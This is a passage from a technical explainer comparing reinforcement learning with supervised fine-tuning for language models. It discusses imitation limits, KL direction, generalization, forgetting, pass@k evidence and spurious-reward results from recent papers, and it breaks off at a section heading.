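Much of this success depends on features that RL on language models lacks. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 continuations in a tree search guided by the network. Training then pushed the network toward the moves the search had favored, using the same cross-entropy loss as SFT. In effect, the network was imitating a stronger player, itself plus the search. In the final system, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point gap means winning about 75% of games. A language model trained on sampled rollouts has no such search to improve its attempts.

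Go also provides a useful score from the first game, because one side wins even when both play at random. A language model with random parameters would never solve an algebra problem, so every reward would be zero.

Chess shows that models can also surpass the players they imitate. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games, limiting each network to games by players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 without RL.

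They did so only at low temperature. Temperature is a sampling setting, and lowering it shifts probability toward the options that the model already finds most likely. At the normal setting of 1, a perfect imitator of $k$ players chooses moves with their average probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The imitator's expected reward is then the average of the players' expected rewards, which cannot be higher than the best player's. A temperature near zero turns the average into a majority vote. Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time and spread their mistakes over many other moves, playing none of them more than 20% of the time. The imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but finds it every time near zero. The same reasoning applies to a single player who makes random mistakes.

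The improvement in the chess networks came mostly from a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often lose through occasional blunders that other players would not make.

A vote cannot correct a mistake that most players share. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025),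 by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, lists removing errors as one of three ways a model can surpass its source, along with skill selection and skill generalization.

RL with a verifier can overcome a mistake that most people make. Suppose 70% of people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle and 30% get it right. A model that imitates them is right 30% of the time at temperature 1 and never right near temperature 0, where it picks the most common answer. A verifier rewards only the correct answer, so RL can raise that 30% toward 100%. Imitation therefore limits a model much more when the people it learns from make the same mistake than when they make different ones.

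### Where does the new information come from?

A model that trains on its own output seems to have nothing new to learn from. Swamy and colleagues examine this puzzle in its hardest form, RL from human preferences. The reward model learns only from a set of human comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgments, so training the policy directly on the comparisons should work at least as well as RL.

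Direct preference optimization (DPO), one such method, raises the probability of the answer that people preferred relative to the one they rejected, without a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that training directly on preferences gives the same policy as training through a reward model if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum.

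In practice, the online method did better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods by training Pythia, a family of open models, to summarize text. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and the same human comparisons, and both used DPO to update the model. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the researchers trained both versions on smaller parts of the data.

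The team tested several simpler explanations. The two versions took the same number of training steps, so extra training was not the cause. Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely helped, which makes it unlikely that more samples made the optimization easier. The online step still improved an offline-trained model when all the comparisons came from one narrow source.

Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, in which a rule for judging answers can be simpler than a rule for producing them. To judge a route through a maze, for example, a program only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing a route requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If the judging rule is simpler, a network can learn it accurately from fewer comparisons. RL then searches only for policies that score well under that rule, so it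 has far fewer policies to consider than a learner that must fit the comparisons directly. RL's extra computing replaces examples that the learner would otherwise have needed.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which made them much simpler to write, and online training raised the win rate by only about 1 point. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order. A model that judges by this score would have to contain the reference for every text, so it could simply output the reference. Online training did not improve the score, although another round of offline training raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

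These tests are good evidence because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But there are only two, both on one kind of task with fairly small models, and a two-word summary may leave little for any method to improve. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as a larger one, which supports the explanation too.

The puzzle is less severe for RL with verifiable rewards. An answer key or a test suite comes from outside the model, so each verdict adds information about which attempts were right, and nobody has to learn the judging rule from examples. Mathematics with known answers therefore offers both a check that is much simpler than a solution and a score that is not just a summary of old data.

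### Covering every solution or settling on one

SFT and RL also treat multiple good answers differently. The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

With $p$ as the target and $\pi$ as the model, the left-hand version is forward KL and the right-hand one is reverse KL. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the target, so it pushes the model to cover the whole target. Reverse KL is infinite if the model produces anything the target excludes, but it increases only by a limited amount if the model ignores part of the target.

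Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing forward KL from the examples to the model. Swamy and colleagues prove that RL with a bonus for keeping the policy random is the same as minimizing reverse KL to a target distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is its reward. If correct answers earn a large enough reward, they receive nearly all of the target's probability.

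Take a problem with two correct methods, A and B, each with two steps. The steps do not mix, so A followed by B fails. Half of the training examples use A and half use B. Suppose the model is too weak to take its first step into account when it chooses the second. If it picks A with probability $q_1$ in the first step and $q_2$ in the second, its chance of success is

$$q_1 q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$$

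| Model | Success | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time at each step | 50% | 0.69 | infinite |
| Always A | 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

SFT leads to the first row, where the model writes AA, BB, AB and BA equally often, and half of its answers fail even though every example was correct. RL leads to the second row, or to the same result with B. If the model starts with a probability of exactly one half for each method at each step, the average RL update is zero. But a batch with slightly more successes for one method shifts the model toward that method, and later updates push it further the same way.

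A model that can read its own first step avoids this problem. After SFT, it begins with A or B equally often, continues with the same method and always succeeds. RL cannot increase that model's reward, because every mixture of the two methods already earns the full reward, though sampling noise may still make the model drift toward one method. The direction of the divergence therefore matters most when a model cannot reproduce its examples exactly, which is also when compounding errors are hardest to avoid.

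Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran an experiment close to this example. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the start. The model learned one or both of two methods: working forward from the start, which suits the first type of problem, and working backward from the result, which suits the second.

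After SFT on a random mixture of the two strategies, the model chose between them at random and solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. RL on problems with six to nine steps then raised its accuracy on those harder problems to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one strategy leveled off at about 60% with forward reasoning and 50% with backward reasoning. During RL, the mixed model kept both strategies and learned which one suited each problem, which the random mixture could not teach it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge, so this success depended on SFT teaching both.

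Settling on one answer helps only when one answer is enough. If a user wants ten different story ideas, a model that always gives the highest-scoring one is worse than a model that reproduces the range of its training examples. The direction of the divergence also does not determine how much either method disturbs a model's other abilities, so researchers have had to measure that effect.

### Conditions that favor RL

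In theory, RL should beat imitation when the model already succeeds some of the time, reliably checking a solution is simpler than producing one, and any correct answer will do. The case for RL is stronger when answers are long and the model cannot copy them closely, or when the available teachers make the same mistakes. Competition mathematics meets most of these conditions once a model can solve a few of the problems.

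A company that wants short customer letters in its own style is in nearly the opposite position. Its staff can supply good examples, the aim is to resemble them, and a program cannot easily judge the tone. SFT is the natural choice. It is also the natural place to start on a problem that the model never solves, even if the answer is easy to check.

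## Does RL generalize better and forget less than fine-tuning?

A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer letters also wants the model to handle letters unlike the examples (generalization) and to keep the abilities it already had. Losing those abilities through later training is called catastrophic forgetting. RL did better than SFT on both counts in several 2025 comparisons. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 then traced much of the difference to the training text and settings, which the earlier comparisons had not kept equal.

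### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts images as well as text, on two tasks. In a card game, the model received four playing cards and had to combine their values into an expression equal to 24, using each card once. In a navigation task, it followed written instructions through city streets.

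The team then changed the rules for some tests. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but the test prompt gave them the values 11, 12 and 13. In navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use directions such as "slightly left". Other tests kept the rules and changed the pictures.

The team first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that point with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each.

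| Task | Change in the test | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | values of face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | values of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | names of directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | names of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
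| Navigation, images | routes in cities around the world | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The navigation figures count single correct steps, except in the last row, which covers 18 whole routes. More SFT lowered the model's score on every changed task, while RL raised it. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is the best support for the paper's title, because the prompt stated the new rule and the model had usually followed it before the extra SFT. But RL's gains under the card game's new rules were small, and in the image version of navigation with renamed directions, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

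The two methods also differed in their training conditions. Each SFT example showed one ideal answer. In RL, the model could make up to five attempts at a hand of cards, reading the verifier's message after each failure, and the test allowed repeated attempts too. Chu and colleagues checked whether this explained the result by running SFT on records that included mistakes and verifier messages, and performance under the new rules still fell. But with the same computing budget, RL raised the card-game score under the new rules by 5.99 points with ten attempts and by only 0.48 with one. Without feedback between attempts, RL avoided SFT's decline but generalized hardly better than the starting model.

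RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. When the team applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the scoring program could not extract an answer from them. A little SFT fixed the format, but too much was harmful, since RL could not restore the performance of a copy so overfitted that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. DeepSeek-V3-Base had needed no SFT before RL, which Chu and colleagues attributed to differences between the base models.

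### From mathematics to other tasks

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on math improves its other abilities. They used Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, using only the correct answers, and two others with SFT on solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote one set with long reasoning and one without. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

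| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT, short solutions | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Each figure averages four benchmarks. (The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.) SFT on mathematics did carry over to other reasoning, which here means science, medicine, programming and planning, and it beat RL on planning. The large difference was in the last column, which covers tasks such as answering questions about a passage and following formatting instructions.

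One example suggests that SFT did this damage by spreading the teacher's style of thinking aloud to tasks that did not need it. The team asked the models to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets, then counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The RL model's answer had 14. The answer from the SFT model trained on long reasoning had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several instances of "Wait".

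Some of the lost points may be due more to the format of the answers than to lost knowledge. On a test of telling facts from fabrications, SFT with long reasoning lowered the model's score from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests the model had stopped answering in the format the scoring program required. Users would still notice this fault, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

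Huan and colleagues used the same base model, problems and number of passes through the problems for SFT and RL, but the amount of text differed. SFT used one solution per problem, while RL generated 16 each time a problem came up, or more than a million over the run. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was also 50 times higher for SFT ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). RL made about four times as many updates, which offsets only a small part of that difference.

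They also examined more than 20 public models and found the same pattern. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while four of the five RL models improved. But all five RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, so those seven had more ability on these tasks to lose.

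### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model forgets correlates with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The paper attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own samples, which keeps the model from moving far from its starting point.

Two equally accurate models can differ in how far they are from the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of its attempts and by method B in 0.1%, and fails in the rest. SFT on expert solutions that all use B would teach it to use B every time. Its KL divergence from the starting model would then be $\log(1/0.001)$, or about 6.9. In RL, successes by method A are 200 times as common, so nearly all the reinforcement goes to A. A model that always uses A would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be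 $\log(1/0.2)$, or about 1.6, less than a quarter of the SFT model's.

The measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. On competition mathematics, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT on short solutions. On an instruction-following test, which neither model had trained on, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT. A correlation with distance doesn't explain why a model moves so far from the base model, which could be due to the text, the learning rate, or both.

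*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to the training text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers found that models trained with RL learned new tasks at least as well as those trained with SFT and forgot much less, which they linked to the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimizes. They also found that REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, could protect old abilities as well as GRPO. The choice of advantage formula mainly affected how much the model gained on the new task.

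Their most useful comparison used SFT throughout and varied only how recently the model had generated the training text. A model trained on text from its initial version forgot severely. When the model generated fresh text at the start of each pass through the data, as in STaR, it forgot less. SFT on text saved from an RL run also reduced forgetting, though RL itself reduced it most. These results suggest that RL's protection against forgetting comes mostly from fresh text and does not require a reward-weighted update. They also complicate the argument from distance, because SFT caused severe forgetting even on text from the initial model, which is about as close to the starting point as training text can be.

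### Separating the text from the learning rate

Switching from SFT to RL changes the source of the text, the feedback, the objective and usually the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used distillation to change these one at a time. A teacher model supplied its probabilities for every token, and either the teacher or the student wrote the text. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence between teacher and student and set the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They kept everything else the same and ran each combination three times.

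In the main experiments, the teachers were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on one task in medicine, science or arithmetic, and the students started from Llama 3.2 1B. The best average accuracy was 72% when students trained on their own text and 73% when they trained on the teacher's. To measure forgetting, the team compared scores on seven other benchmarks before and after training. The average changed by at most 1.3 points in any combination at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate.

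Who wrote the text mattered much less. In a test of more closely spaced learning rates on the arithmetic task, students that trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. A low learning rate also did not always limit what students learned. With forward KL, accuracy on the trained tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both rates.

This result agrees with *RL's Razor* in one respect, since larger updates can move a model further from its starting point whatever text it trains on. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that on-policy text is what prevents forgetting. It also casts doubt on the comparison by Huan and colleagues, who used the higher learning rate tested here for SFT, though their model was 14 times larger.

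On-policy text did help with generalization. Among students trained on an easier version of the arithmetic task, those that had practiced on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher on problems with four numbers. But the advantage did not reliably last. After all the students had 300 updates of RL on four-number problems, the strongest results came from some that had trained on the teacher's text, even though they had scored near zero before RL.

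The experiment isolates the effect of the text's source well, but it is limited evidence about RL. The main comparison used no reward, and the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Teacher and student also came from the same model family, so the teacher's text may have been closer to the student's own than a contractor's would be. On longer math solutions, averaging 622 tokens, one version of on-policy training did perform better at the lower learning rate. Piskorz and colleagues call this result suggestive because they ran each condition only once.

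### Rewriting expert solutions in the model's own words

If text close to the model's own is easier to learn from, a developer could rewrite expert solutions until they are close enough. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, define the ideal rewrite. Let $p$ be the starting model, $C$ the set of acceptable solutions to a problem, and $Z$ the total probability that $p$ gives to them. The distribution closest to $p$ that contains only acceptable solutions is

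$$p_C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

It drops the failures and keeps the model's own preferences among the successes. For any other source $\pi$ of acceptable solutions,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_C) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term is the minimum distance for any source of acceptable solutions. In the example with methods A and B, $Z$ is 0.201, so the minimum distance is about 1.6. An expert who always uses B adds another 5.3.

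Rejection sampling draws from $p_C$ directly, but when $Z$ is tiny almost every attempt fails. The method of Karan and colleagues, projection sampling, begins with the expert solution instead. The model sees that solution and part of a draft, and continues the draft in its own words. The program then replaces the old draft $y$ with the new one $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')\,\kappa(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,\kappa(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

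where $\kappa(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current draft is $y$. This favors drafts that the model would be likely to write without seeing the expert's solution. The $\kappa$ terms correct for some drafts being easier to propose than others. After ten such steps on each stretch of text, the result goes into an ordinary SFT dataset.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry problems with solutions by GPT-5, and separately on medical questions with answers from an existing dataset. Another method in the comparison, on-policy self-distillation, has the model write its own answers while a copy that can see the expert solution supplies the token probabilities. The columns for old abilities average five tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. (The paper prints 59.7 for the starting average, but the five scores average 60.3.)

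| Training | Chemistry | Old abilities | Medicine | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 60.3% | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| SFT, expert text | 61.8% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| SFT, simple rewrites | 61.3% | 55.8% | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 50.1% |
| SFT, projection sampling | 66.0% | 58.6% | 45.8% | 51.6% |

Here the source of the training text strongly affected how much the model forgot. The team tried several learning rates for every kind of SFT, so a poorly chosen rate is a less likely explanation than in the 2025 work. But the rate that gives the best accuracy on the new task may not be the one that causes the least forgetting. In medicine, asking the model to rewrite each answer once gave most of the benefit, though every method still lost more than eight points of old ability.

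Only the mathematics experiment included RL. Qwen2.5-3B started at 31.5% on problems from the three hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. SFT on the dataset's own solutions lowered its score to 24.3%, GRPO raised it to 45.7%, and SFT on text from projection sampling raised it to 49.5%. On tests of old abilities, GRPO and projection sampling both stayed within a point of the starting average. The comparison favors SFT because the team tuned the SFT settings but used default settings for GRPO, and because SFT used worked solutions that standard GRPO did not. A variant of GRPO that also used those solutions reached 47.0%.

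Karan and colleagues report a much bigger lead on MATH-500, where their model scored 58.2% and the GRPO model scored 31.3%. That result looks unreliable. MATH-500 comes from the same benchmark and includes easier problems, so a model that solves 45.7% of the harder levels should not drop to 31.3% on it. A difference in how the test extracts answers might explain the drop.

Projection sampling also gives up some of SFT's savings in compute. By the paper's formula, rewriting one solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires sampling more than 100,000 tokens, or as many as in 80 complete attempts. The developer does this once, before training. The rewritten text also suits only the model that produced it. Qwen did worse when trained on text rewritten for Olmo, another open model, than with any other method.

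### Giving SFT as much text as RL

RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT in these comparisons often trains on one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined SFT with as many solutions per problem as RL has attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 math problems and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. RL with eight rollouts per problem raised the average score from the base model's 33.8% to 43.8%.

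The SFT data came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and from the model that RL had just produced. It initially contained one correct solution per problem and later matched RL's total of about 138,000 rollouts.

| Source of SFT text | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| RL-tuned model | 38.7% | 43.7% |

SFT generalized as well as RL when it used the RL-tuned model's text and the full number of rollouts. Compared with the top-left cell of the table, changing only the source of the text adds 3.8 points, and increasing only the amount adds 1.8. Doing both adds 8.8, so extra text helps much more when it comes from the RL-tuned model.

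SFT on a mixture of 90% text from the RL-tuned model and 10% from the stronger model scored highest, at 44.4%. That is only 0.6 points above RL, each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and the team trained each model only once. With a different base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6%, against 42.5% for RL. It is safer to conclude that SFT matched RL than that it beat RL.

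The benefit came from more distinct rollouts as well as more training. Three passes through the 39,623 correct rollouts used roughly as much compute as one pass through the full set, but led to lower scores on general reasoning.

The other 98,641 rollouts ended in wrong answers, but adding them to the SFT data still improved general reasoning. Hou and colleagues argue that most of the steps in these rollouts were sound. Qwen3-32B rated the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of the sample they had it check. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones made little difference (43.4%, against 43.7%). By this stage, the model was probably learning how the RL-tuned model works through a problem more than which answers are right.

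More rollouts also exposed the model to a wider range of methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as parity arguments and double counting. Data from the RL-tuned model covered 132 methods with eight rollouts per problem and 101 with one. A model trained without the solutions that used rare methods used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It answered 40 questions correctly with them, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full range. This shows that SFT passes rare methods on to the model, though the model could have solved some of the same questions in other ways.

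Answer format matters here too. In the comparison with one solution per problem, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between RL and SFT on text from the stronger model. That SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10% because each question has ten choices. As in the test of facts and fabrications, the model was probably not giving its answers in the expected format.

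Hou and colleagues used the same base model, problems and number of rollouts for RL and SFT, and roughly matched the compute used for updates. However, the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT. The training text also differed somewhat, because RL trains on rollouts from a model that keeps changing, while the SFT text came from the final version of that model.

At least 90% of the training text that gave SFT its best results with Qwen2.5-7B came from a model already trained with RL. SFT matched RL by imitating that model's output, much as Qwen2.5-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so a developer who wanted to repeat this would have to complete the RL run first. With text from the stronger model alone, SFT stayed seven points behind RL.

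### How much belongs to the algorithm?

The update rule itself seems to account for little of RL's better generalization. Hou and colleagues found that the difference between RL and SFT shrank to 0.1 points once the text and its amount were suitable. GRPO's particular formula does not seem to be what prevents forgetting either, since REINFORCE did well in *Retaining by Doing*.

The learning rate probably explains much of SFT's poor record on forgetting in 2025, but the direct evidence comes from small students. It is unlikely to explain everything. Hou and colleagues matched RL's generalization using SFT with a learning rate ten times that of RL, while in the experiments of Karan and colleagues, SFT on expert text caused a great deal of forgetting even after tuning. The source of the text therefore matters too, at least when it comes from a very different writer. None of these studies varies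 the source, the volume and the learning rate together on a large model, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much each contributes.

RL's main contribution is the training text it generates. With only problems and a verifier, it produces a large and varied set of solutions in a style the model can learn from, and it updates that set as the model changes. The same text can also work well for SFT afterward. If expert solutions already exist, rewriting them can replace some of that work, and RL can still improve the model further. When Karan and colleagues applied GRPO to the math model they had trained on rewritten solutions, its score on the hard problems rose further, from 49.5% to 54.5%.

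## Does RL find solutions the base model lacked?

RL trains a model on its own generated text, so it may be unable to teach the model new abilities. Researchers have disagreed about this since early 2025. Some think RL only makes the base model's occasional correct solutions common. Others think it also leads to solutions that the base model would almost never produce. Ordinary accuracy rises in both cases, so experiments have to measure what the base model can do with many more attempts.

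### What would count as new?

A base model gives every possible token some probability, so it has some chance of producing any solution. In that sense, RL cannot produce anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that even tokens drawn at random would form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Calling a solution "new" therefore means little unless we specify how many attempts the base model gets.

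| Chance of success per attempt | pass@256 | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 693 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 693,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003% | 693 million |

A problem in the second row looks unsolvable after 16 sampled attempts but easy after 10,000. The base model could in principle solve a problem in the last row, but even if DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million rollouts of the R1-Zero run on that one problem, the chance of a single success would have been about 0.5%. If a model solves such a problem half the time after training, it has, for all practical purposes, gained an ability.

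The sampling settings matter too. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs one of the dropped tokens cannot appear in the test, however many attempts the model gets.

### With enough attempts, the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models, mostly from other research groups, with their starting models. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

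The team also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Accuracy, training problems | Accuracy, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150. By then the model was improving much faster on its training problems than on new ones, so some of the drop may be due to overfitting to a small training set.

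The RL-trained models also solved almost nothing that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained one solved 20, including one the starting model had missed. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. A stronger model's text can contain solutions the learner would not find by sampling.

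Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but often narrow the range of solutions it can reach. Their results support this for the models they tested, but RL does not always narrow that range. MaxRL and training on failures alone both raised pass@$k$ above the base model's in most comparisons, and the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero run raised pass@1024 early in training.

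### How many of the right answers are lucky?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models don't guess that blindly, but a high pass@$k$ on this test is weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues knew about this difficulty, so they read some of the solutions themselves. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then checked solutions to the hardest of those left. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model did so for four of six.

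At least one of the solutions that Yue and colleagues accepted is not sound. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of the items listed. In the solution they print as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then gets 805 for a quantity that should be 905. The two errors cancel, and the model arrives at the right answer, 73. Its final equation uses the right method, so the answer is not a pure guess.

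In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, which uses the same formula as pass@$k$ but counts a rollout only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. The team could not read that many solutions by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one several times.

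They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. Under ordinary pass@$k$, the base model caught up as usual. Under the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and the easier AMC23 contest, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

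Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the chance that a rollout's reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage of a rollout with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. If 20% of rollouts are sound, and sound and unsound reasoning succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the average advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the verifier never reads it.

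But an update can only reinforce sound reasoning that is already in the group, so the argument doesn't show that RL can produce such reasoning where the base model had none. The improvement is also incomplete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still flawed.

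Their experiment makes it doubtful that the base model really catches up on hard problems. But the experiment covers only one pair of models, and the judge may favor the long, careful style of reasoning it learned from DeepSeek-R1.

### Some models improve under random rewards

Most of these comparisons used Qwen models, which respond unusually to RL. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the apparent learning must have come from abilities the model already had.

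Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which GRPO usually applies to each token separately. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes would cancel out on average. With the usual limit, clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth. A token that starts at 90% cannot rise by a fifth, so only the lower limit affects it. Clipping therefore limits how far likely tokens fall but not how far they rise, which makes the model favor them even more.

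Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen2.5-Math wrote computer code as part of its reasoning more often when trained with random rewards. The share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose along with it.

Other researchers suspect simpler causes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the gains from random rewards did not carry over to Llama or OLMo models, which suggests that Qwen2.5's training text may have contained the test problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported gains, including these, are measured from a baseline lower than the score the model achieves with an ordinary prompt before RL. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can help a model that trains only on mathematics it already does well, but that across a broad mixture of prompts they made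 the model's output more random and damaged its abilities.

These explanations can all be partly true. If any of them is, an improvement on one Qwen model is poor evidence that the model learned something from the reward. Comparing the result with random rewards, or with a different model family, is an easy way to check.

### Which words carry the improvement?

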